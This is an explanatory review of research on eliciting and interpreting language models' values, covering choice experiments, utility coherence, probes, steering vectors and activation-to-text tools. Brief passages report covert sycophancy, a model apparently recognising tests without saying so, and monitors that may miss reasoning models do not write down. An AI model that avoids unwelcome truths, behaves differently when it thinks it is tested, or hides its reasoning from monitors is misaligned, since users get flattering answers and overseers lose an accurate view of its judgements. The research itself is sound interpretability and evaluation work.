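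Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48 and 100 per cent of a model's answers were neutral. They also ranked the same 16 values by the models' forced choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, this ranking's correlation with the one from the abstract comparisons was about 0.2 when the model had to choose a value in each comparison, and about 0.7 when it could be neutral and the researchers dropped the neutral answers. Some of the forced preferences between abstract values apparently carried over to the dilemmas, while others were mostly noise. When the models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because few decisive choices remained.

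Adding a neutral option doesn't always change a model's choices much. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that it rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than 5 percentage points. People can be indifferent too. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose several items from each of 50 menus, and most were indifferent between at least some of the goods. It makes sense to collect a model's choices both with and without a neutral option and to report the two sets separately.

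### Harder tests of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that coherent values should extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a 10 per cent fall in poverty to a new museum should also prefer a 20 per cent fall. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. Models compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A coherent model should have chosen a better version at least as often as a worse one.

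On average, this held at every step in 59.5 per cent of the series. The rate ranged from 10 per cent for a model without post-training to 80 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models saw two versions together, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time.

The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole series, even if the series rises overall, as most did. But a model that always rejected an outcome, however good it became, would pass, and Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. The results suggest that utilities are a fair guide to broad preferences but a poor one to close comparisons. The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest, although letting the models reason first helped all three sizes.

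Different kinds of question can also produce different utilities. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements in several ways and found that none of the models gave answers that all fitted one utility. Sometimes a model's preferred offer changed with the type of question.

Even consistent utilities may not affect what a model does in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices 94.4 per cent of the time. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is close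 to chance.

The models could have done better work. When the researchers urged them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The models also did worse work for harmful causes than for no cause at all, so consequences made some difference. A helpful assistant arguably should work equally hard for any legitimate cause, so the null result doesn't prove that the preferences were unreal. But it does mean that a preference found in one setting, including an overall rating in a grid, may not act as a motive in another.

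### Choosing tasks and then doing them

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, brought choice closer to behaviour by having 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. They ran three experiments:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| A task with some number of items, or one with twice as many | Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors |
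| Two questions to answer | Models favoured explaining concepts over recommending products or making ethical judgements |
| Two work tasks from different sectors | Models favoured professional, scientific and technical work over real estate |

In the second experiment, the researchers included questions based on what the models wrote when free to write anything. Almost every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every type of question that people had asked. In the third, the researchers cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money, but the models were not told this before they chose.

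Wang and colleagues report utilities in Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, on which a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one. The best and worst types of question were usually more than 600 points apart, and a 600-point gap means a 97 per cent chance of choosing the better one. The researchers added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each model's tendency to favour the first or second option. In Llama 3.3 70B, the tendency to choose the first work task was worth 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. If the analysis neither included that term nor averaged over both orders, this tendency could outweigh any preference about the work.

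Another analysis resembles the rating stage of a grid with supplied constructs. The models labelled 514 questions on 15 features the researchers had listed, such as how helpful an answer could be. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected the choices with the others held constant. A high chance that an honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 points. Between two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the one with this feature only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, meaning the model avoids a truth the user won't like instead of denying it.

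The finding is directly relevant to the novelist, who asks for an opinion and may not welcome an honest one. Sycophancy could explain why the model avoids such questions, but they may also be harder to answer well or more likely to touch on subjects that post-training taught the model to avoid. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that choices may depend on features that merely correlate with the ones they labelled.

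A halo effect could also contribute. The aversion was particularly strong when a model labelled a question uncomfortable and other models disagreed. The researchers take this as support for their interpretation, but the model's general dislike of the question could also have influenced the label it gave.

### Ranking thousands of values

An ordinary answer can also be treated as a choice between values. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, a researcher writing as Tim used 43,960 questions that Zhang and colleagues had collected in 2025. Each question gives a model a chance to express two values. In one, a volunteer on a criminal case asks how to recover deleted files, which sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing". An automatic grader scored how strongly each answer expressed each value. Tim treated every question as a contest between its two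 values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, with an extra term for questions worded to favour one value.

This produced a ranking of 3,302 values for each model. To test the rankings, Tim fitted them to 90 per cent of the questions and predicted which value would win in the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The predictions were right 88.1 per cent of the time for Grok-4, 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini, all of which are now old models. The low figure for o4-mini might mean that its priorities vary with the situation, or that the two values in each question didn't describe well what its choices depended on.

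Each value also appears in only about 27 questions on average, which is little data for ranking so many values. The labels came from values Claude had expressed in real conversations, so Tim was ranking Grok-4's values in another model's terms. Tim warns that some labels are hard to interpret without reading the questions behind them.

Tim also took requests that models might refuse and rewrote them to appeal to a value the model ranked highly. This generally had no effect on refusals. He suggests that post-training may have instilled something like firm rules that override other values. A single ranking can't easily represent a rule that applies only in certain situations.

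### What a ranking leaves open

Suppose three replies are rated (5,5), (3,3) and (1,1) for honesty and kindness. Any model that gives positive weight to both qualities will rank the replies in that order, so we can't tell from the ranking whether a model cares mostly about honesty or mostly about kindness.

The sizes of the utilities don't help either. If a reply's utility is the weighted sum of its ratings, (5,5) is ahead of (3,3) by twice the honesty weight plus twice the kindness weight. The choices therefore reveal only the sum of the two weights. A reply rated (5,1) is ahead of one rated (1,5) by four times the honesty weight minus four times the kindness weight, so a choice between these two depends on the difference. The Bradley–Terry formula gives:

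| Honesty weight | Kindness weight | (5,5) beats (3,3) | (3,3) beats (1,1) | (5,1) beats (1,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 83% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 83% | 83% | 17% |

If the more honest replies are always also the kinder ones, a researcher can't tell from a model's choices whether it prefers them for their honesty or their kindness. Adding a thousand more such replies wouldn't help, even if the model's utilities for all of them were perfectly coherent.

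A 50–50 split is also ambiguous. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) makes this point about people. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or 1,000 strangers may be torn between two strong priorities, whereas little is at stake if the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Bradley–Terry reduces each choice to a single difference between scores, which may be close to zero in both cases. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using those to interpret their choices, which is close to what a grid would do for a model.

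They also describe priorities that no single comparison can show. For example, someone may want a rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately, which depends on how the rule treats everyone else. A grid whose elements are single replies can't show such priorities either. To find out whether a model cares about treating all novelists alike, the researcher would have to use whole policies as elements, such as "praises famous writers and criticises beginners".

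### Using a grid to find the conflicts

In the invented grid, only five of the 15 pairs of replies require a choice between a more honest reply and a kinder one. The clearest is blunt criticism (5 for honesty, 1 for kindness) against false praise (1, 4). Gentle criticism (5, 5) is higher on both qualities than the warm but vague reply (2, 4), so choosing it would not show which quality counts for more.

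With 100 rated replies, a program could search all 4,950 pairs for those that differ in opposite directions on two constructs and hardly at all on the others. Twelve constructs form 66 possible conflicts, so testing each with ten pairs of replies would take 660 comparisons, or 1,320 if each pair is shown in both orders. The program that Mazeika and colleagues used also looked for informative pairs, but it favoured those with similar utilities. Two replies can have similar utilities because strong considerations cancel out or because little is at stake, and the grid's ratings help to tell these cases apart.

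Some conflicts will have no suitable pair of replies. For example, if no reply in the set is honest and unkind, the researcher has to write one. The choices can also expose gaps in the grid. If two replies have the same ratings on every construct but the model picks one of them 95 times out of 100 in both orders, the grid is probably missing something, and that pair is worth asking about again.

### Testing the case for each method

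Supporters of choice experiments can argue that what a model does matters more than how it describes actions, and that choosing requires no vocabulary. GPT-4o's unequal treatment of lives shows that choices can reveal something a model might deny. But choosing A in a test is a narrow kind of behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to direct questions to predict their final moves in economic games, with success that varied by game and model. Wang and colleagues' tasks are better evidence because the models had to do the work, but they are still mainly evidence about how models choose tasks.

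To explain the utilities, researchers also have to name the features that might account for them. Wang and colleagues could detect an aversion to unwelcome truths because they had put that feature on their list. If the models also avoided questions for a reason missing from the list, the analysis would have overlooked it or attributed its effect to a related feature. The best reason to use a grid is that it could supply the missing feature.

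That advantage remains unproven. In the VibeCheck study, axes that a model found in the answers predicted people's preferences no better than a ready-made list did. A grid can also create constructs, much as forced choices can create preferences. A model shown a triad will nearly always name some difference, even if that difference plays no part in its judgements. The interviewer could allow the answer "no difference that matters", but a model may seldom use it.

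The questions from *AI Revealed Preferences* would make a good test of the grid. A researcher could elicit constructs from triads of these questions, have each model rate the questions on them, and see whether the ratings predict its choices on new pairs better than the paper's 15 features do. If they do, the researcher could look for pairs in which the most useful new construct conflicts with unwelcome truth. Otherwise, it would be simpler to keep the paper's list and look for conflicts within it.

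## What does a grid add to reading values from inside the model?

Grids and choice experiments both use a model's outputs. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If a pattern in those numbers tracks how good the model considers a reply to the novelist, they can read the judgement without asking the model. They can also alter the pattern and see whether the judgement changes.

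### Finding, reading and steering a direction

At each layer of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, the activations for a piece of text form a list of 2,048 numbers. We can treat each list as a point in 2,048-dimensional space and look for a direction that leads from flattering replies to honest ones.

The simplest method is to average the activations for some honest replies, do the same for some flattering ones, and subtract the flattering average from the honest one. Suppose each list of activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for honest replies and (1, 2) for flattering ones. The direction would be (2, −1). To read a new reply with activations (2, 1), we multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The honest average scores 5 and the flattering average 0, so the new reply is three-fifths of the way from the flattering average to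 the honest one.

Another method is to train a probe, which learns the direction from labelled examples:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights that forms the direction, and b is a constant. *VISPA* (2026), a method for steering models towards chosen values, finds its directions this way. It uses pairs of positive and negative examples with matched contexts so that the direction doesn't reflect differences in topic.

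A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. For example, the length of a reply can probably be read from the activations even if it doesn't affect the model's judgement. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a limit of probing, since probes detect correlations rather than causes. The correlation can also be too weak to be useful. When Heidari and colleagues compared their probe for recognising tests with a judge's ratings of the models' answers, the correlation peaked at about 0.17, and a random direction did nearly as well.

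Steering tests whether a direction has any effect. The researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations and lets the network carry on from there:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

*BACH-V* (2026) reads a value from the activations with a probe, then adds the same direction to the activations while the model answers one choice question many times, and measures how the answers shift. According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), the log-odds of a preferred answer at first change almost linearly with the steering strength α, and then the effect breaks down. A steady shift at moderate strengths is therefore better evidence than a sudden one at a high strength, where the model may be malfunctioning. Even a steady shift shows only that adding the direction can change a choice, not that the model normally uses that direction to choose.

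### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for the main direction of judgement in Qwen2.5-14B, now an old model. They gave it 175 statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked whether it supported or opposed each one. They then ran a principal component analysis on the model's activations, where a grid would use ratings. At layer 28 of 48, the first component explained 26.3 per cent of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions. No other component's correlation reached 0.3.

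Steering along this component also changed whether the model classed news headlines as positive or negative, and which word it picked from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect". It had no significant effect on choices between neutral words, such as "apple" and "banana".

The same direction separated true statements from false ones. Lu and colleagues call it the valence–assent axis because it seems to represent both what the model rates as good and what it classifies as true. When the model judged claims about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", the claims' scores on this axis correlated at 0.995 with their scores on a direction taken from the alphabet task. The researchers found similar axes in seven other models.

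The 0.995 correlation is weaker evidence that the tasks share something than it appears. Claims about the alphabet are either right or wrong, so their activations probably form two clusters, and any two directions that separate the clusters well will give closely correlated scores. The steering results are stronger evidence. But "support", "positive" and "right" are all ways of agreeing, so what the tasks share may have more to do with agreement than with goodness. The word pairs count somewhat against this, since they contain no claim to agree with.

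The researchers also chose most of the statements so that the model would support about half and oppose half, and they asked only for its position. These choices make a large component for support and opposition likely. Almost three-quarters of the variance was outside that component, so other constructs could account for much of it.

The most worrying result for a grid is that steering a model can change the reasons it gives. Lu and colleagues steered the model while it reasoned towards an answer. When steered to accept that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, it wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it focused on their differences when steered towards "no" and cited how biologists classify them when steered towards "yes". The second case is harder to spot because both reasons are true.

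The model could likewise have come up with a stated construct to fit a verdict it had already reached. Asking how replies differ, rather than which is better, reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because the model may evaluate the replies anyway. Still, the researchers imposed the verdicts in the experiment, so it doesn't show how often a model's own verdicts produce its reasons.

### A preference vector

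Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from choices instead of stated opinions. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done with outcomes. They then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict the utilities from the model's activations at the end of each task's text. The probe's weights are what they call the preference vector. Its predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks as follows:

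| | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on familiar topics | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Tasks on a topic left out of the training | 0.83 | 0.87 |

A probe might predict a model's choices just by detecting the kind of task, for example if the model usually preferred fiction to coding. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, which represents a task's content but plays no part in the model's choices. The probe trained on the model's own activations predicted the choices better, and its advantage was larger on topics left out of the training.

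A harder test kept the content the same and changed the persona. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and added replies that complied. These are the average scores of the harmful versions minus those of the harmless ones, for Gemma:

| Persona | Preference vector | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil character | +1.15 | −1.01 |

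The preference vector's ranking reversed, but the encoder's didn't. Telling the model to lie did reverse the encoder's scores for true and false statements, so the encoder can respond to instructions. Gemma's vector therefore seems to represent more than the harmfulness of the text. But in Qwen the gap only shrank towards zero. In Gemma, the gap on harm reversed only when the researchers read the activations at the end of the reply.

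Adding the vector to the text of the first task and subtracting it from the second steered Gemma's choices. As the strength varied from −6 to +6 per cent of the activations' average size, the chance that Gemma picked the first task rose from about 1 to 99 per cent. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The method didn't produce a similar swing in Qwen, so the evidence that the vector affects choices comes only from Gemma.

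The vector affected choices most at layer 23, but the probe generalised best at layer 32. A preference may therefore be easiest to read in a later layer than the one where it most influences choices. Gilg and colleagues also found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences, so the direction they used is one of several.

They tested whether personas share this direction. The evil character's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's, yet a probe trained on the assistant produced predictions that correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's utilities. That correlation is weak, but a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative one. Steering with the assistant's vector also moved the choices of all six personas they tried, from about 5 to 95 per cent on average. The personas apparently use some of the same mechanisms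 to form different preferences. However, the probes essentially did not transfer between the default Qwen assistant and a version that the researchers had retrained as a sadist.

A preference vector could give the grid researcher an overall rating that doesn't depend on whether the model will report one. Like a utility, though, it gives only a single number for each reply and doesn't show the reasons for the preference.

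### Confidence and hidden valence

Some directions have names that suggest preference but represent something else. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, to mean the likelihood that the current approach will succeed. They built conversations in which a model had to guess a hidden rule, such as including a dash in a paragraph. They then compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the text satisfied the rule.

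The resulting axis scored correct code higher than code with bugs. Steering towards high value made the model correct itself less often on maths problems, and steering towards low value made it backtrack more. But raising the value of an option in the user's prompt didn't make the model choose it more often. The axis appears to track the model's confidence in what it is doing, so a reply could score highly because it was easy to write.

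However, confidence and preference aren't completely separate. After Jiang and colleagues trained models to pick a particular word, that word had the highest score among the options in 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent. The trained models also wrote fewer comments in their code when told to use the word in variable names.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) made an emotion direction from first-person passages about states such as contentment and dread. They had seven open models write about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. Each model then reprocessed its finished text, with the direction added only during the passages about one zone. Berg and Kaiser then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The words were identical in every condition, and only the stored activations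 differed.

In five of the seven models, the choice shifted robustly towards the zone with positive steering and away from the zone with negative steering, in proportion to the steering strength. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero. One of the two exceptions was Gemma 3 27B, where the preference vector had worked well. Emotional valence and preference may be different directions in that model. But the two experiments also differ in method, since Gilg and colleagues steered the options themselves in the prompt where the model made its choice.

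The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. The models seem to have stored the valence as a property of the zone rather than as a memory of how they had felt. Similarly, an overall rating in a grid is about how good an action is, not how the model felt while reading about it.

Berg and Kaiser also tested versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent before post-training and still small after the model had learned to imitate sample answers. It emerged mainly when the model trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which supports the idea that post-training connects evaluation to choice. In ordinary use, the activations follow from the text, so two replies with the same wording and context couldn't differ in hidden valence as the zones did. The experiment still shows that a choice can depend on something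 that isn't evident in the model's words.

### Several moral directions

Two other studies found several directions, whereas Lu and colleagues found one. Both used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on a few distinct concerns.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models for five of these: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They found a direction for each concern by averaging the activations for short scenarios about it and subtracting the average for scenarios about the other concerns or about breaches of mere convention. They then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had already labelled by concern, and the scores separated the posts in line with the labels. Steering the models along these directions also shifted their moral answers in the expected ways.

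This method is biased towards finding separate directions. If all the scenarios activated a general sense that something was wrong, subtracting the activations for one set from those for another would remove much of it. The result is good evidence that models can distinguish unfairness from disloyalty, but weak evidence either way on whether they also have a general evaluation.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) instead compared moral sentences with neutral ones, which leaves a shared element in place. It covered the same five concerns plus liberty, in three small models without post-training. It measured how closely the six directions aligned by taking the cosine between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

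If every pair had a cosine of 0.26, each direction would have a cosine of 0.62 with the average of all six, so the directions would have a good deal in common while remaining distinct. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the common part as specifically moral, but notes that the study didn't control for emotional content. Moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, so the directions may share a response to emotional content in general. Sentences that are emotional but not moral, such as ones about a bereavement or a lottery win, could help to test this.

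The shared part may also not be approval. These probes learned to tell moral content from neutral content, so a high score on the care direction means that a sentence is about care or harm, not necessarily that the model considers the act good or bad. A grid construct such as honest–flattering must distinguish its two poles, but a probe that detected honesty as a topic might score both highly.

The theory sorts the concerns into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups together. The study found no sign of this division. But six directions can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would have had a one in ten probability of arising by chance.

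Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on dilemmas that set two concerns against each other, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two concerns accounted for 2.7 times as much of each dilemma's direction as those for mismatched concerns did, but most of the dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict. A model may therefore represent an honest but unkind reply as more than the sum of its honesty and its unkindness, and a weighted sum of construct ratings would miss the difference.

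### One evaluation fed by many constructs

A network can contain both a single general evaluation and many separate constructs. It could represent honesty, kindness and respect in earlier layers and combine them in a later one, much as the regression on the invented grid combines three constructs into one overall rating. Lu and colleagues mention a similar theory that the brain converts different kinds of reward into a common currency so that it can compare them.

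Principal component analysis would then find the combined evaluation first if it varied most in the researcher's examples. Probes for particular concerns would find its separate parts, so both kinds of study could be right about the same model.

The opposite order is also possible. A model might form a general evaluation first and derive its honesty rating from that, which would be the halo effect inside the network. Steering can help to tell these apart. The researcher would steer along an honesty direction and collect overall ratings, then steer along the preference vector and collect honesty ratings:

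| Direction steered | If honesty feeds the evaluation | If the evaluation colours honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Overall rating changes | Overall rating stays the same |
| Preference vector | Honesty rating stays the same | Honesty rating changes |

Both ratings might change, since a model could judge partly by honesty and also overrate the honesty of replies it likes. The sizes of the two changes would then help show how strong each effect is. Both ratings could also change because the two directions overlap, so the researcher has to measure the overlap.

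### Testing honest–flattering inside a model

Suppose a grid suggests that honest–flattering affects how an open model judges replies. The researcher would first write a few hundred pairs of replies to requests about songs, business plans and meals as well as novels. One reply in each pair would be honest and the other flattering, with similar length and warmth. If the honest replies always criticised and the flattering ones always praised, the direction found from the pairs might represent criticism and praise instead. Some pairs should therefore contain identical praise and differ only in a note about the replier's private opinion, as in the single-change test.

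Next, the researcher would record the activations at the end of each reply and calculate the direction at every layer. With few examples, chance may strongly affect the direction. Reblitz-Richardson had only 32 training pairs for each concern, so he resampled them 200 times, recalculated the direction each time, and treated the original as stable if its average cosine similarity with the new directions was above 0.8. The same check would work here.

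The researcher would then score new replies on the direction, including replies to kinds of request that weren't in the examples, and compare the scores with the model's written honesty ratings. A text encoder given the same training examples provides a baseline. It may do well, because honesty is partly a feature of the text, and this wouldn't count against the construct. Cases where the encoder and the activations disagree are the most useful. If the activations match the model's written ratings better than the encoder does in these cases, the direction captures something about how this model applies the construct.

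Next, the researcher steers the model by adding the direction to one reply while the model compares that reply with another, in both orders and at several strengths, and repeats the test with overall ratings. By chance alone, the honesty direction would have a larger effect than all of 99 random directions of the same size only 1 time in 100. The strengths need a limit because strong steering can make answers incoherent. When Gilg and colleagues steered all of Gemma's text, at most 4 per cent of its answers were incoherent at strengths up to 5 per cent of the average activation, but 97 per cent were incoherent at 10 per cent.

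Random directions are an easy comparison to beat, because "honest" is a word of praise and its direction probably includes some general approval. The researcher can remove that part:

v′ = v − (v·u)u

Here v is the honesty direction and u is the preference vector, both scaled to a length of 1. If their cosine is 0.6, removing the part of v that lies along u leaves v′ with a length of 0.8, and the researcher scales v′ back to a length of 1 before steering. If v′ still changes the overall ratings, general approval along u can't explain the whole effect. If the effect disappears, the result is ambiguous, because honesty may influence this model's judgement only through the part that the researcher removed.

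Steering avoids the side effects of rewriting, because it can make the model treat a reply as less honest without changing the reply's text. Steering may have its own side effects, so the researcher should check that it changes the written honesty ratings but barely changes the ratings for kindness and usefulness. If steering and rewriting both shift the overall rating as expected, that is strong evidence that the model uses the honest–flattering construct.

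A failure to steer is weaker evidence. The preference vector didn't steer Qwen's choices, though it predicted them better than it predicted Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest this may be due to Qwen's different architecture. Outside researchers also can't run these tests on a model whose developer keeps the network private.

A grid supplies the list of constructs to look for inside the model. Neither of the moral foundations studies could have found a direction for honesty, because honesty isn't one of the theory's categories. Those categories also come from research on people, and a model might use different ones. It might, for example, sort replies by whether they give a verdict at all, separating a refusal to comment from blunt criticism. No one would build a probe for that without some reason to suspect it.

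### Translating activations into text

A newer technique might find constructs without a list. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. They reward the first copy more when the reconstruction is closer to the original. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

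The descriptions can reveal things a model doesn't write down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers also used the technique to find cases where Opus seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. It would be useful to know whether a model does this while filling in a grid.

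But the descriptions also contain made-up details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text doesn't mention. The general themes are more reliable than the details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring pieces of text. In one experiment, the researchers edited a description so that a planned rhyme on "rabbit" became one on "mouse", then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The steering worked only about half the time.

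Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely, which has proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on models in use are now built on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. If this continues, a model's written reasons may become a poorer guide to its judgements, and internal checks on stated constructs will matter more.

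A researcher could collect these descriptions while a model compares replies to the novelist, and look for themes that recur across many comparisons. A theme such as "the writer will be embarrassed later" could become a construct with the poles "embarrassing later" and "safe to act on", even if the model never named it in a triad. It would need the same tests as any other construct, because the describer is also a language model and may produce plausible reasons as easily as the model in the interview does.
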